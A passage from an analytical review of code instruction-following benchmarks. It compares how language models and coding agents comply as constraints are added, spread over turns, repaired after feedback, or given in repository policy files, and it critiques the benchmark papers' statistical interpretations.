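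Failures can cluster because one mistake breaks several dependent constraints, or because an answer contains no usable code. In CodeIF and CIFE, a favorable verdict on one constraint might also bias the judge's verdict on the next. This bias is unlikely to explain all the clustering, since failures also cluster in MultiCodeIF, where checkers verify the data-structure constraints.

On SWE-IF's BigCodeBench tasks, the leading models' failures on different constraints look almost independent. The rules have little to do with one another (a long line doesn't make a docstring more likely to be wrong), and each has its own checker. GPT-5 did slightly worse than the calculation from its average pass rate suggests. This can happen when every list mixes easy and hard constraints. For instance, if failures are independent and a model satisfies one constraint 50% of the time and another 90% of the time,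 it satisfies both 45% of the time, but squaring the average rate of 70% gives 49%.

### From one constraint to five

SWE-IF is the best available test of how models perform as constraints accumulate within a single prompt. Zhong and colleagues ran every model with one, two, three, four and five constraints on the same tasks. The table averages their results over 31 models for the BigCodeBench tasks and 24 for the LiveCodeBench tasks.

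| Constraints | BigCodeBench, per-constraint | BigCodeBench, all-constraint | LiveCodeBench, per-constraint | LiveCodeBench, all-constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2% | 77.2% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 56.5% | 66.1% | 44.5% |
| 3 | 74.2% | 41.4% | 67.0% | 31.4% |
| 4 | 73.5% | 30.7% | 67.0% | 23.0% |
| 5 | 73.5% | 23.5% | 67.1% | 17.0% |

On the LiveCodeBench tasks, models satisfied the same average share of constraints with five in the prompt as with one. The rate at which they satisfied every constraint therefore fell from 67% to 17% because they had to meet more constraints at once. The average share changed slightly for individual models, from a gain of 3.0 points for DeepSeek-V3 to a loss of 4.8 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

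The per-constraint rate did fall on the BigCodeBench tasks, for all 31 models and by an average of 3.8 points. But even if every model had kept its one-constraint rate and failures were independent, the average all-constraint rate would have dropped to 29%, which accounts for about 48 of the 54 points lost. Zhong and colleagues point out that the probabilities multiply, but they still describe the decline as a collapse and as a sign that models struggle with multiple instructions.

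o3-mini fell the most, from 80.7% to 71.7%, while GPT-5 lost only 1.1 points. This conflicts with CIFE, in which Gunnu and colleagues single out o3-mini for maintaining its compliance as constraints increase. However, they plot how often a model meets all its constraints, and this rate drops little when the per-constraint rates being multiplied are high.

Functional correctness also declined as constraints accumulated. On the BigCodeBench tasks, the average functional regression was about 2.5% with one constraint and 5.85% with five, so over 40% of the loss came with the first constraint. On the LiveCodeBench tasks, it rose from about 2% to 6.61%. The pattern was less regular for individual models. On the BigCodeBench tasks, for example, o4-mini regressed by 9.4% with two constraints but only 5.9% with three.

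### Position in the list

Zhong and colleagues also measured compliance by position in the five-constraint prompts. These are the averages over all models:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench tasks | 76.0% | 72.6% | 72.3% | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| LiveCodeBench tasks | 68.2% | 66.4% | 67.9% | 66.0% | 67.1% |

Zhong and colleagues compare the dip on the BigCodeBench tasks to the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models use information in the middle of a long text less. The comparison is surprising because these prompts are only a few hundred tokens long. They acknowledge that the LiveCodeBench results don't have the same U shape, although the first position still has the highest average.

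Part of the pattern may come from which constraints appeared in which positions. The order was random but the same for every model, so if the constraints in one position happened to be harder, all the models would do worse there. This would explain the zigzag on the LiveCodeBench tasks, where 23 of the 24 models did worse on the fourth constraint than on the third. Difficulty with constraints in the middle of a list wouldn't produce a zigzag.

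The reported average for two-constraint prompts on the BigCodeBench tasks is 74.9%, so if the first constraint's rate stays at 76% or 77%, the second's must be about 73%. The second constraint would then have done about as badly at the end of a list of two as near the middle of a list of five. Models may favor whatever comes first, or the second constraints may have been harder. Running the same tasks with the constraints in different orders would distinguish these explanations.

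### Adding constraints to an existing task

MultiCodeIF has harder versions of 165 data-structure tasks, with one more constraint at each level. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* reports these results:

| Model | Per-constraint rate, levels 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 | All-constraint rate, levels 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% → 49.4% → 47.7% → 42.4% | 54.5% → 18.8% |
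| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.3% → 51.8% → 45.9% → 43.9% | 50.3% → 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.2% → 49.1% → 45.5% → 39.2% | 55.2% → 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.8% → 42.7% → 41.6% → 35.5% | 44.8% → 13.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.8% → 36.1% → 38.6% → 32.0% | 41.8% → 10.9% |

The paper's abstract reports a drop from 54.5% to 18.8% but omits that this is GPT-4o's result for one category. The five-model average fell from 49.3% to 15.7%.

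Here the per-constraint rate does fall, by an average of 10.7 points. Multiplying the rate by the number of constraints gives the average number an answer satisfied, which was 0.49 at level 1, then 0.92, 1.32 and 1.54 at the next three levels. The second and third constraints each added about 0.4, but the fourth added only 0.23. The fourth constraint may have made models more likely to break the other three, or it may have been harder to satisfy. The paper describes the added constraints as further demands on the data structure, such as its size or how the program processes it, but the paper's example of a level-2 task adds an algorithm constraint. Separate results for each constraint would show whether models broke the new constraint or the old ones.

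The paper also overinterprets two small patterns. It suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from level 1 to level 2 because the extra constraint made the task clearer, but the gain was only 1.5 points on 165 tasks, well within chance. It also argues that long lists of constraints bring strong and weak models closer together, exposing a limitation they share. The gap between the best and worst all-constraint rates did shrink, from 13.4 to 9.7 points, but multiplying compliance rates across constraints pushes every model's rate toward zero, which shrinks the gaps between them. The relative gap grew, with the best model complying 1.3 times as often as the worst at level 1 and 1.9 times as often at level 4.

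### Comparing tasks with short and long lists

CIFE, IFEvalCode and CodeIF compare different tasks that happen to have different numbers of constraints, so they provide weaker evidence about the effect of adding constraints. In Gunnu and colleagues' curves for CIFE, o3-mini holds up best, GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model decline, and DeepSeek-Coder-33B drops steeply. The models would rank in the same order even if each one's chance of meeting any single constraint stayed constant as constraints were added. If each model met constraints independently at its overall rate, going from three constraints to ten would lower its chance of meeting all of them from 90% to 71% for o3-mini, from 79% to 45% for GPT-4o and from 50% to 10% for DeepSeek-Coder-33B. Every model also did worse on CIFE's harder tasks, which could contribute to the decline if those tasks have more constraints.

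Yang and colleagues plot IFEvalCode scores against the number of constraints but don't discuss the trend in the main text. Even a clear downward curve would be hard to interpret, because IFEvalCode has no per-constraint rate to compare it with.

CodeIF's hard tasks average only 1.8 more constraints than its easy ones. DeepSeek-V3 satisfied every constraint on 35.9% of the hard tasks and, based on its overall score, about 47% of the easy ones. If it satisfied each extra constraint 82% of the time, independently of the others, its rate would fall from 47% to about 33%. The actual drop was slightly smaller, so these figures don't suggest that longer lists made individual constraints harder to satisfy.

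### Constraint decay in coding agents

*Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) reports much larger losses, but mainly in functional correctness rather than compliance. In the study, presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, coding agents had to build the server for a website where users publish articles, comment on them and follow one another.

Every agent received the same interface specification, about 500 lines long, which defines 19 operations such as creating an article. A test suite sent 32 requests to the finished server and made 291 checks on the responses. Because the tests used only the interface, an agent could organize the code behind it in any way that satisfied the constraints. There were three kinds of constraint:

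- The architecture constraint requires four layers of code in separate directories, each depending only on the layer below.
- The database constraint requires either PostgreSQL or SQLite.
- The third constraint requires a particular object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that lets a program handle database records as ordinary objects.

At level 0, the prompt specifies only a web framework, the library that handles requests. Levels 1, 2 and 3 add one, two and all three constraints, though an ORM constraint never appears without a database. The ten possible combinations, each used with eight frameworks, give 80 tasks. Dente and colleagues ran each task three times. To save money, they tested MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2 on only 16 tasks.

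The table gives the average share of the 291 checks that passed for the eight combinations of model and harness that scored above 50% at level 0. The Mini-SWE-Agent harness gives the model only a command line, while OpenHands adds tools for editing files and searching code.

| Model and harness | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6% | 97.0% | 87.3% | 78.6% |
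| MiniMax-M2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 88.6% | 92.5% | 66.8% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4% | 66.4% | 52.6% | 46.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4% | 70.9% | 62.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 49.3% | 27.1% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 73.0% | 51.7% | 42.7% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, Mini-SWE-Agent | 51.7% | 46.8% | 27.1% | 23.7% |

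The average loss from level 0 to level 3 was 30 percentage points. All eight combinations ended lower than they began, but not all fell at every step. GPT-5.2 regained 21 points when the third constraint was added. Dente and colleagues attribute this to the ORM requirement making it clearer how the program should access its data. The gain could also be chance, since the three models on the smaller set had only 12 runs per level.

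A system can score high on this measure and still rarely succeed completely. At level 3, MiniMax-M2.5 with OpenHands passed 78.6% of the checks, but only 8.3% of its runs passed every check and satisfied the constraints.

#### Compliant servers that don't work

Dente and colleagues set a server's score to zero if it broke a constraint. Removing this penalty changed no score by more than 2.7 points, so most of the decline comes from servers that didn't work properly. The researchers also had GPT-5.2 classify the failed runs of two models under Mini-SWE-Agent. It attributed only two of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 194 failures, and none of MiniMax-M2.5's 28, to constraint violations.

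However, the compliance checks are lenient. They search the code for patterns. The ORM check, for example, passes if the library's name appears in the list of packages to install, so an agent could pass it and still write its database queries by hand. The study is therefore stronger evidence that constraints can break working code than that agents reliably follow constraints.

About 71% of both models' failures were logic errors, in which the server started but behaved incorrectly. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, 47% of these were database problems, either queries that returned the wrong results or crashes while using the database or ORM. Another 23% were authentication faults. Half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors occurred because the Fastify framework rejected certain requests with an empty body. A person independently labeled 50 of Qwen3-Coder-Next's logic errors and agreed with GPT-5.2's labels on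 49.

#### More constraints or more work

To measure the effect of each constraint, Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt included it. Requiring PostgreSQL lowered the share of passed checks by 19.3 points, requiring SQLite by 14.3, and the architecture constraint by 9.1. The two ORM constraints lowered it by 1.5 and 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Each comparison adds exactly one constraint, so what the constraints require matters much more than how many there are.

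The database constraint also makes the task bigger. At level 0, an agent can keep articles and users in the program's memory, but with a database it also has to define tables and write queries. Average output per run doubled from about 12,900 tokens at level 0 to 26,200 at level 3. Part of what Dente and colleagues call constraint decay is therefore the ordinary difficulty of building a larger program. That difficulty still matters to developers, who usually need a database.

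The framework, which is a constraint at every level, mattered about as much as all the other constraints combined. Averaged over three models under both harnesses, servers passed 51.4% of the checks with Express, 24.2% with FastAPI and 18.5% with Hono. Dente and colleagues suggest that agents do better with frameworks that make their behavior explicit than with ones that rely on hidden conventions. For Hono, they suggest a different cause, an extra setup step that may be rare in training data.

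Another 20 tasks required the agent to restore features, such as commenting, that had been removed from existing repositories. The removed code ranged from 161 to 2,604 lines. The repositories already had a layered architecture, PostgreSQL and an ORM, but the prompt didn't list these as requirements. GPT-5.2 with OpenHands did best, fully succeeding on 55% of the tasks, while Qwen3-Coder-Next managed 13% to 17% depending on the harness. Agents therefore also struggle when they start from existing code, but we can't tell how much the constraints contributed because there was no version of the tasks without them.

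### Isolating the number of constraints

A longer list of constraints can be harder to satisfy for reasons other than its length. The added constraints may be more difficult, as in MultiCodeIF's levels, or may conflict with earlier ones. Constraints may also interact. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* tested every combination of an output format, a persona and an urgent tone, and found that some features that did no harm separately greatly reduced correctness when combined, although the GPT-4.1 models resisted the effect. These features concern the prompt rather than the code, but the same method would work for code constraints.

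The cleanest way to measure the effect of number alone is to track compliance with one constraint on one task while varying how many others accompany it. SWE-IF comes close. Its design implies that the one-constraint prompts use the first constraint from each list. If so, compliance with that constraint can be compared when it appears alone and when four others follow it. With the four others, average compliance fell from 77.2% to 76.0% on the BigCodeBench tasks and rose from 67.1% to 68.2% on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Up to a total of five, additional constraints seem to make little difference to compliance with the first.

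This comparison covers only the first position, and the selection process had already removed conflicting constraints. A better experiment would draw random subsets of different sizes from a pool of compatible constraints and shuffle each subset several times, so that every constraint appeared equally often at each list length and position. It should also include prompts padded with neutral text, because a longer prompt alone can lower a model's score, as Qi and colleagues found in mathematics. Extending the lists to 13 or more constraints would show whether the small effect in SWE-IF grows at the lengths CodeIF uses.

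## Constraints given over several turns, and repair after feedback

CodeIF-Bench and SWE-IF compare constraints given with the task to constraints given in later turns. In MultiCodeIF, the constraint is given with the task, and a model that breaks it gets feedback and another try.

### CodeIF-Bench: every earlier test still applies

CodeIF-Bench gives the same constraint either with the task or one turn later. In longer conversations, it adds several constraints one at a time, and an answer succeeds only if it passes the original tests and the tests for every constraint so far. Wang and colleagues report these pass rates for four of their nine models. "Simple" tasks need only Python's standard library, while "same-file" tasks depend on other code in the file.

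| Model | Simple, no constraint | Simple, one constraint with the task | Simple, one constraint a turn later | Simple, several turns | Same-file, no constraint | Same-file, one constraint with the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 50.9% | 48.6% | 26.4% | 56.6% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.4% | 47.3% | 50.1% | 29.1% | 33.9% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 54.3% | 51.4% | 46.2% | 30.0% | 51.7% | 17.6% |
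| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.3% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 28.1% | 39.0% | 17.4% |

Delaying a constraint by one turn made little difference on the simple tasks. Seven of the nine models did worse and two did better, and the average fell from 43.7% to 41.1%.

The same-file tasks were much harder once a constraint was added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 30 points on them, compared with 9 on the simple tasks. The prompts are long, averaging about 9,600 tokens, and the constraints may also be harder, since two of the nine types apply only to project code. No model solved any task that needed code from other files. Wang and colleagues ran the longer conversations only on the simple tasks, partly to save money and because the same-file scores were already so low.

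Much of the drop over several turns would happen anyway, because each turn adds another test that the program must pass, but Wang and colleagues treat it as a failure to follow instructions as a conversation goes on. Across the nine models, adding one constraint cut the average pass rate from 51.3% to 43.7%, or to about 85% of what it was. If every constraint cut it by the same proportion, the pass rate would be 27% after four constraints and 23% after five. The reported average over several turns is 24.1%, for conversations that Wang and colleagues describe as having at least five turns. CodeIF-Bench has no version that puts all these constraints in one prompt, so it can't show whether spreading them over several turns lowers the pass rate.

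A later experiment by some of the same researchers supports the same conclusion. In *CodeMEM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on 40 same-file conversations with nine constraints each, and measured the share of constraints given so far that the current program satisfied. With the full conversation in the prompt, this share was low from the start but did not fall steadily. It was 37.5% after the first constraint and 35.3% after the ninth, and stayed between 34% and 44% throughout.

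CodeMEM is a memory system that tries to stop a model from undoing its earlier changes. It compares the syntax trees of successive versions, and if a new edit reverses an old one, the model must rewrite the code. The system raised the average share of satisfied constraints from 38.4% to 42.8%. The test used only 40 conversations, so part of that gain could be chance.

### SWE-IF: five constraints together or one by one

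SWE-IF has the comparison that CodeIF-Bench lacks, with the same five constraints given together or one per turn. In the turn-by-turn version, Zhong and colleagues first had the model solve the original problem, and they graded only its last program. These are the averages over all models:

| | BigCodeBench tasks, together | BigCodeBench tasks, one per turn | LiveCodeBench tasks, together | LiveCodeBench tasks, one per turn |
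|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-constraint rate | 23.5% | 28.0% | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Functional regression | 5.9% | 9.5% | 6.6% | 9.9% |

The regression figures for the BigCodeBench tasks come from the detailed results. The paper's text gives slightly different averages, 5.76% and 9.31%.

Giving a model the constraints one at a time improves compliance but breaks more working programs than giving them all at once. On the BigCodeBench tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku lost 21% of its original score when it got the constraints one at a time and 9% when it got them together. One plausible reason is that the model has to return a complete program at every turn, which gives it five chances to introduce a bug.

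The pattern has exceptions. On the LiveCodeBench tasks, nine of the 24 models, including five of the seven leading ones, lost less correctness with turn-by-turn editing. Claude 4 Opus regressed by 2.3%, compared with 9.0% for a single prompt. On the BigCodeBench tasks, however, the same model satisfied all five constraints less often when they came one by one (42.1% against 46.8%). A developer choosing between the two styles would need results for the particular model.

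Zhong and colleagues suggest that separate turns let a model make targeted revisions. The wording of the follow-up prompt may also help. It asks the model to review the code and break any line that exceeds the length limit, while the single prompt asks for code whose lines are within the limit. Nobody has tested the follow-up wording in a single prompt.

SWE-IF also directly measures forgetting. On the BigCodeBench tasks, the average model satisfied the first constraint 80.5% of the time just after receiving it, but only 74.7% of the time after receiving four more. On the LiveCodeBench tasks, the rate fell from 75.6% to 69.7%. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the largest loss, at 19 points on the BigCodeBench tasks, while GPT-5 improved slightly. Forgetting also explains why models comply best with the last constraint in a conversation, since no later edit can undo it.

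*FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark for building websites through conversation, also reports mixed results. GPT-4o passed more checks over several turns (56.0%) than with a single prompt (51.4%), but it lost 21.4% of the features it had built earlier. Having an agent recheck the old features after each turn cut this loss to 0.4%.

### CodeAlignBench: one request about existing code

Mehralian and colleagues found the largest benefit from giving a constraint later, as a follow-up to existing code. These are average compliance rates for ten models:

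| Language | Instruction with the problem | Instruction as a follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 62% | 81% |
| Java | 62% | 77% |
| JavaScript | 56% | 81% |

All ten models improved in all three languages. GPT-4o gained the most in Python, from 51% to 83%, and o3-mini had the highest follow-up score there, at 93%.

Some of the improvement probably comes from the design, since a model that is given the existing code has a clearer request. The grading also differs, because the verifier compares the old and new programs in the follow-up setting but otherwise checks only the new one. Success means only that the model followed the instruction, so a model that added the requested comments but broke the program would still pass.

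### Why CodeIF-Bench and SWE-IF seem to disagree

In both CodeIF-Bench and SWE-IF, compliance falls steeply between one constraint and several. In SWE-IF, it drops from 80.5% after one turn to 28.0% after five on the BigCodeBench tasks. Conversations improve compliance in SWE-IF only when the number of constraints is held constant. This difference in what is compared explains most of why conversations appear to make models worse at following instructions in CodeIF-Bench but better in SWE-IF.

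The two suites also define success differently. CodeIF-Bench uses a joint score, so a program that satisfies the new constraint but fails an original test counts as a failure. SWE-IF scores compliance and correctness separately, so the same program would pass on compliance and fail on correctness.

This difference in scoring probably doesn't explain everything. Zhong and colleagues don't report a joint score, but if correctness and compliance were independent, the share of BigCodeBench programs that were both correct and compliant would still be about 14% higher, in relative terms, with one constraint per turn. In CodeIF-Bench, delaying a constraint lowered the joint score slightly. The kind of constraint may matter, since many in CodeIF-Bench change what the program does, such as how it handles an edge case, while those in SWE-IF mostly concern style and structure. SWE-IF's system prompt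 also reminds the model to satisfy every instruction in the conversation and keep the program working.

The suites also test different sets of models, but four appear in both. When a single constraint came a turn later, compliance on SWE-IF's BigCodeBench tasks rose by 7.6 points for GPT-4o, 6.1 for DeepSeek-V3, 3.6 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.9 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also gained on CodeIF-Bench's simple tasks, while the other two lost a little. So the two suites' results are roughly consistent about which models benefit from a conversation.

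### MultiCodeIF: telling the model what it broke

*A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* reports results for two models, each with up to four chances to repair a failing answer.

| | First attempt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compliance | 63.0% | 71.2% | 76.5% | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o, compliance | 62.1% | 70.6% | 74.2% | 77.6% | 78.6% |
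| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, share of remaining failures fixed | – | 22% | 18% | 25% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, share of remaining failures fixed | – | 22% | 12% | 13% | 4% |

The paper describes the gap between the models as narrowing by the last round, but it grew from 0.9 points to 4.8.

A gain of 20 points is large, but the repair rate in each round is low for a model that has just been told what is wrong. Even in the first round, both models left more than three-quarters of their mistakes unfixed. The feedback may have contained little new information. The starting scores match those for the tasks with a single constraint, so the experiment apparently used those tasks. In that case, the feedback identified the broken constraint, which was the only one in the prompt, but not where or how the model had broken it.

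### Feedback or extra attempts

Some of this gain could be luck, and the MultiCodeIF paper reports no control with the same number of fresh attempts and no feedback.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) studied repair for functional correctness, where the model has to fix a program that fails its tests. It compared repair with fresh attempts on the same budget and found that repair was not always better, especially on small budgets.

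In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) compared retries with different amounts of feedback. Three small Qwen2.5-Coder models had up to eight retries on each task they failed from a set of 378 short Python problems. The first group of retries repeated the original prompt. The second showed the model its failed program and said only that it was wrong. The third also showed the failing test's input, expected output and actual output.

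| Model size | First attempt | Fresh attempts | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

The smallest model improved on its first attempt by 12 points when it retried with test output, and by 18 when it started fresh. Verma attributes the difference to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program writes nearly the same one again. Models repeated nearly the same program in 33% to 68% of retries that showed it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. The disadvantage of retrying with test output shrank as the models' first attempts got better, and the differences for the largest model could be due to chance.

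İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, studied 290 even harder cases, in which a small model had already failed eight times. Fresh attempts solved 26 of them, while attempts made after seeing only the failed program solved eight. Adding facts from running the program brought the total back to 26. Unlike in Verma's study, the content of the feedback helped, but only enough to offset the harm of showing the failed code.

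Larger models may use feedback better. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), repair matched or beat fresh attempts on HumanEval for three of four models, all except the 8-billion-parameter one. However, the fresh attempts used a high randomness setting and the repairs used none, so the comparison isn't clean. In the CodeMEM experiments, Wang, Zhang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 only that its answer was incorrect and asked it to regenerate the code. Over four retries, its pass rate on 230 repository tasks rose from 40.0% to 50.9%.

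Given these results, some of MultiCodeIF's gain probably comes from the extra attempts, but how much is unclear. Seeing the old program should help a model fix a variable name, which takes only a small edit, but it gets in the way if fixing a bug requires a new approach. Fresh attempts may also work less well for style constraints, because a model that strongly favors one style could repeat the same violation every time.

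The missing experiment would divide MultiCodeIF's failing answers into four groups. The model would simply try again in the first group, be told only that its answer failed in the second, be told which constraint it broke in the third, and be shown the exact line that broke it in the fourth. The experiment should also run unit tests after each round, because MultiCodeIF's repair scores measure only compliance with the constraints. SWE-IF's results show that edits made to satisfy a constraint can break a working program, so some of the repaired answers may no longer do what the task asked.

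## Constraints on coding agents working in repositories

A coding agent may read dozens of files, run tests and edit code before it reports back, and constraints can apply to any of these steps. They come from the harness, which supplies a system prompt and tool descriptions; from the project's developers, who keep standing instructions in a policy file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md; and from the user, who adds requests in the conversation.

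Developers use policy files to govern how an agent works as well as what it writes. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one rule in the agent instructions of 98.2% of projects. The rules covered code in 88.7% of projects, workflow in 85.4% and the agent's behavior in 79.3%. Writing tests and checking the work before calling it finished were two of the most common subjects, each in about half of the projects.

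Agents often break repository rules. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared instructions in real policy files with agents' commits. Average compliance across the 2,053 instructions it could evaluate was 59.8%, with a sharp split between instructions that agents always followed and ones they never followed. The four agent suites check the agent's recorded steps as well as its code.

### From a request to a verdict

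One example comes from the prompt that Zhu and colleagues used to generate ANCHOR's constraints. The task is to fix a bug in a module called camel-file. Before editing `GenericFileConsumer.java`, the agent must run the existing tests to confirm the bug, and after the fix it must run them again. In ANCHOR, a constraint like this passes through these stages:

1. A language model selects relevant types from a list of 78, such as "task-level order", and writes specific requirements for the task.
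2. It links requirements whose order matters with a relation called THEN.
3. A model writes the user's message, which describes the bug and lists the constraints.
4. The agent works on the task while the evaluator records its commands, edits and final report.
5. A checklist has one item for each requirement and another for their order. Each item states what counts as a pass and where to look for evidence.
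6. A program or a judge examines that evidence and returns pass or fail.

Suppose the recorded steps look like this:

```
1. Read GenericFileConsumer.java
2. Edit GenericFileConsumer.java
3. Run the camel-file tests (all pass)
4. Report that the bug is fixed
```

An agent that runs the tests only after its edit never confirmed the bug beforehand, even if its patch is perfect. A program can detect this from the order of the steps. If the agent had run the tests before editing, someone would also have to read the output to find out whether that run reproduced the bug, and ANCHOR can use a judge for that.

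### Scores on the four suites

The table gives the highest-scoring model in each suite.

| Suite | Model | Per-constraint rate | All-constraint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench, Ding and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 28.1% of tasks |
| Harness-IF, Huang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | Not reported |
| MTAC-IFBench, Wen and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | 80.4% | 12.7% of turns |
| ANCHOR, Zhu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.1% | 19.0% of tasks |

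These are not the strongest models of December 2026. Each suite has different constraints and its own way of judging them, so the scores don't show that newer models got worse.

### OctoBench: instructions the user may never see

In 73% of OctoBench's tasks, the harness inserts reminders that the user can't see, and 91% of tasks have rules in the tool descriptions. Some of these instructions appear only after the agent starts working, so they can't all be listed from the prompt. Ding and colleagues therefore had a reference agent based on GPT-5.1 attempt every task 16 times. GPT-5.1 then extracted yes-or-no checks from the record of each attempt and merged them into one checklist per task. This method can miss a rule that applies only to an approach the reference agent never tried.

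Two people reviewed a sample of the checks and found that over 95% were clear, supported by evidence and answerable with yes or no. A task has 32.7 checks on average, so if 5% were faulty and the faults were spread at random, about four in five tasks would have at least one faulty check. A faulty check can fail an agent that did everything right, so the all-constraint rate may be too low.

The eight models had similar per-constraint rates, from 79.8% to 85.6%, but their all-constraint rates ranged from 9.7% to 28.1%. Ding and colleagues attribute the gap between the two rates to fragility over long tasks. But a long list of constraints would produce a large gap even if agents did no worse as a task went on.

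Models had particular trouble with skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for a kind of work. On tasks that involved a skill, Claude Opus 4.5 passed all the skill checks 58% of the time, and MiniMax-M2.1 did so 12% of the time.

Ding and colleagues also told four models which checks they had failed and had them try again. All-constraint rates rose by 7 to 17 percentage points. As with MultiCodeIF's repair rounds, no control group retried without feedback.

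### Harness-IF: following a rule or doing it anyway

An agent that always adds tests will satisfy a rule requiring tests even if it never reads the rule. Huang and colleagues tried to separate such cases from real instruction following. They ran nine models on tasks without the rule to see what each did by default, and labeled a rule by its effect if at least five models agreed. About half of the verdicts were on rules that went against the default behavior.

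| Model | All rules | Rules against the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% |

All 12 models did worse on rules against the default than on the full set of rules in the first column, by an average of 5.8 points. Because the full set includes the rules against the default, the gap between those rules and the remaining ones is larger, at about 12 points.

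The labels are less solid than the method suggests. Only 44% of the verdicts in the second column rely on a label from the nine-model test. Most of the others rely on labels that the researchers assigned in other ways, and for 9% the label's origin is unknown. Still, the gap was also positive for every model on the rules that programs could check without a judge.

About 77% of all failures involved something the agent should have done but didn't, such as a missing verification step. This is mainly because far more rules demanded an action or a minimum than set a ban or a maximum. Agents broke 23.8% of the first kind and 20.8% of the second.

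### MTAC-IFBench: constraints that must last

In MTAC-IFBench, Wen and colleagues start each project with a policy file containing up to eight constraints. Each user message can then add or replace up to two. A constraint stays in force until the user replaces it, and those in the policy file never change. These are some of the per-constraint rates under Claude Code, Anthropic's harness:

| Model | Turns 1–2 | Turns 5–6 | Turns 9–10 |
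|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 77.9% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.8% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 67.7% | 58.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.7% | 70.5% | 62.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 62.5% | 49.7% |

In turns 9 and 10, nine of the 11 models never satisfied every constraint, and the other two did so less than 3% of the time. The growing list of constraints explains some of this drop, but not the fall in the rate at which models satisfy individual constraints. The tasks could account for part of that fall, because only the longer conversations have a ninth turn and the projects become larger and more complicated as the user adds features.

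Agents did very well on constraints they could satisfy once and forget, such as a file's encoding. They did much worse on constraints involving naming, project-wide programming style, coordination of several steps, and quantities. One quantity constraint requires exactly four comment lines in every code file. An agent can satisfy it in one turn and break it in the next by adding a comment.

Harness-IF seems to contradict this, since quantitative limits were its easiest family of rules, with 82.6% compliance. But the two suites use different constraints, and a maximum length is easier to meet than an exact count. Wen and colleagues also asked the model that wrote the constraints to choose ones an agent would probably break unless told otherwise, so the scores are weak evidence of how agents handle ordinary requests.

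### ANCHOR: order and priority in real repositories

ANCHOR's 2,836 constraints cover matters such as which files an agent may change, how it tests the fix and what it reports. Zhu and colleagues tested nine models under two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and Cline, and tested Claude Opus 4.8 under Cline only.

| Constraint category | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Dependencies and build | 72.4% |
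| Security and dangerous operations | 68.7% |
| Scope of the changes | 66.6% |
| Testing | 56.6% |
| Use of tools | 55.7% |
| Workflow | 50.1% |
| Output format and reporting | 41.0% |

The easier categories contain many prohibitions, such as a ban on new dependencies, which an agent can satisfy by not making the prohibited change. The security and dependency figures are less certain because each is based on only 49 constraints.

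Zhu and colleagues also scored relations between constraints. Agents passed 46.7% of the THEN relations, which require the right order, and 58.1% of the AND relations, which require several constraints together. They passed 64.0% of the PRIORITY relations, in which two constraints conflict and the user says which matters more. A PRIORITY relation passes whenever the agent satisfies the more important constraint, while the other two relations require at least two successes, so the higher pass rate isn't good evidence that agents handle conflicts well.

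Five senior engineers reviewed the constraints in 50 of the tasks. They judged 94% of the constraints feasible, 94% consistent with the repository and 96% realistic. But each task has about eight constraints, so if the infeasible 6% are spread at random, full compliance could be impossible on up to about 40% of tasks.

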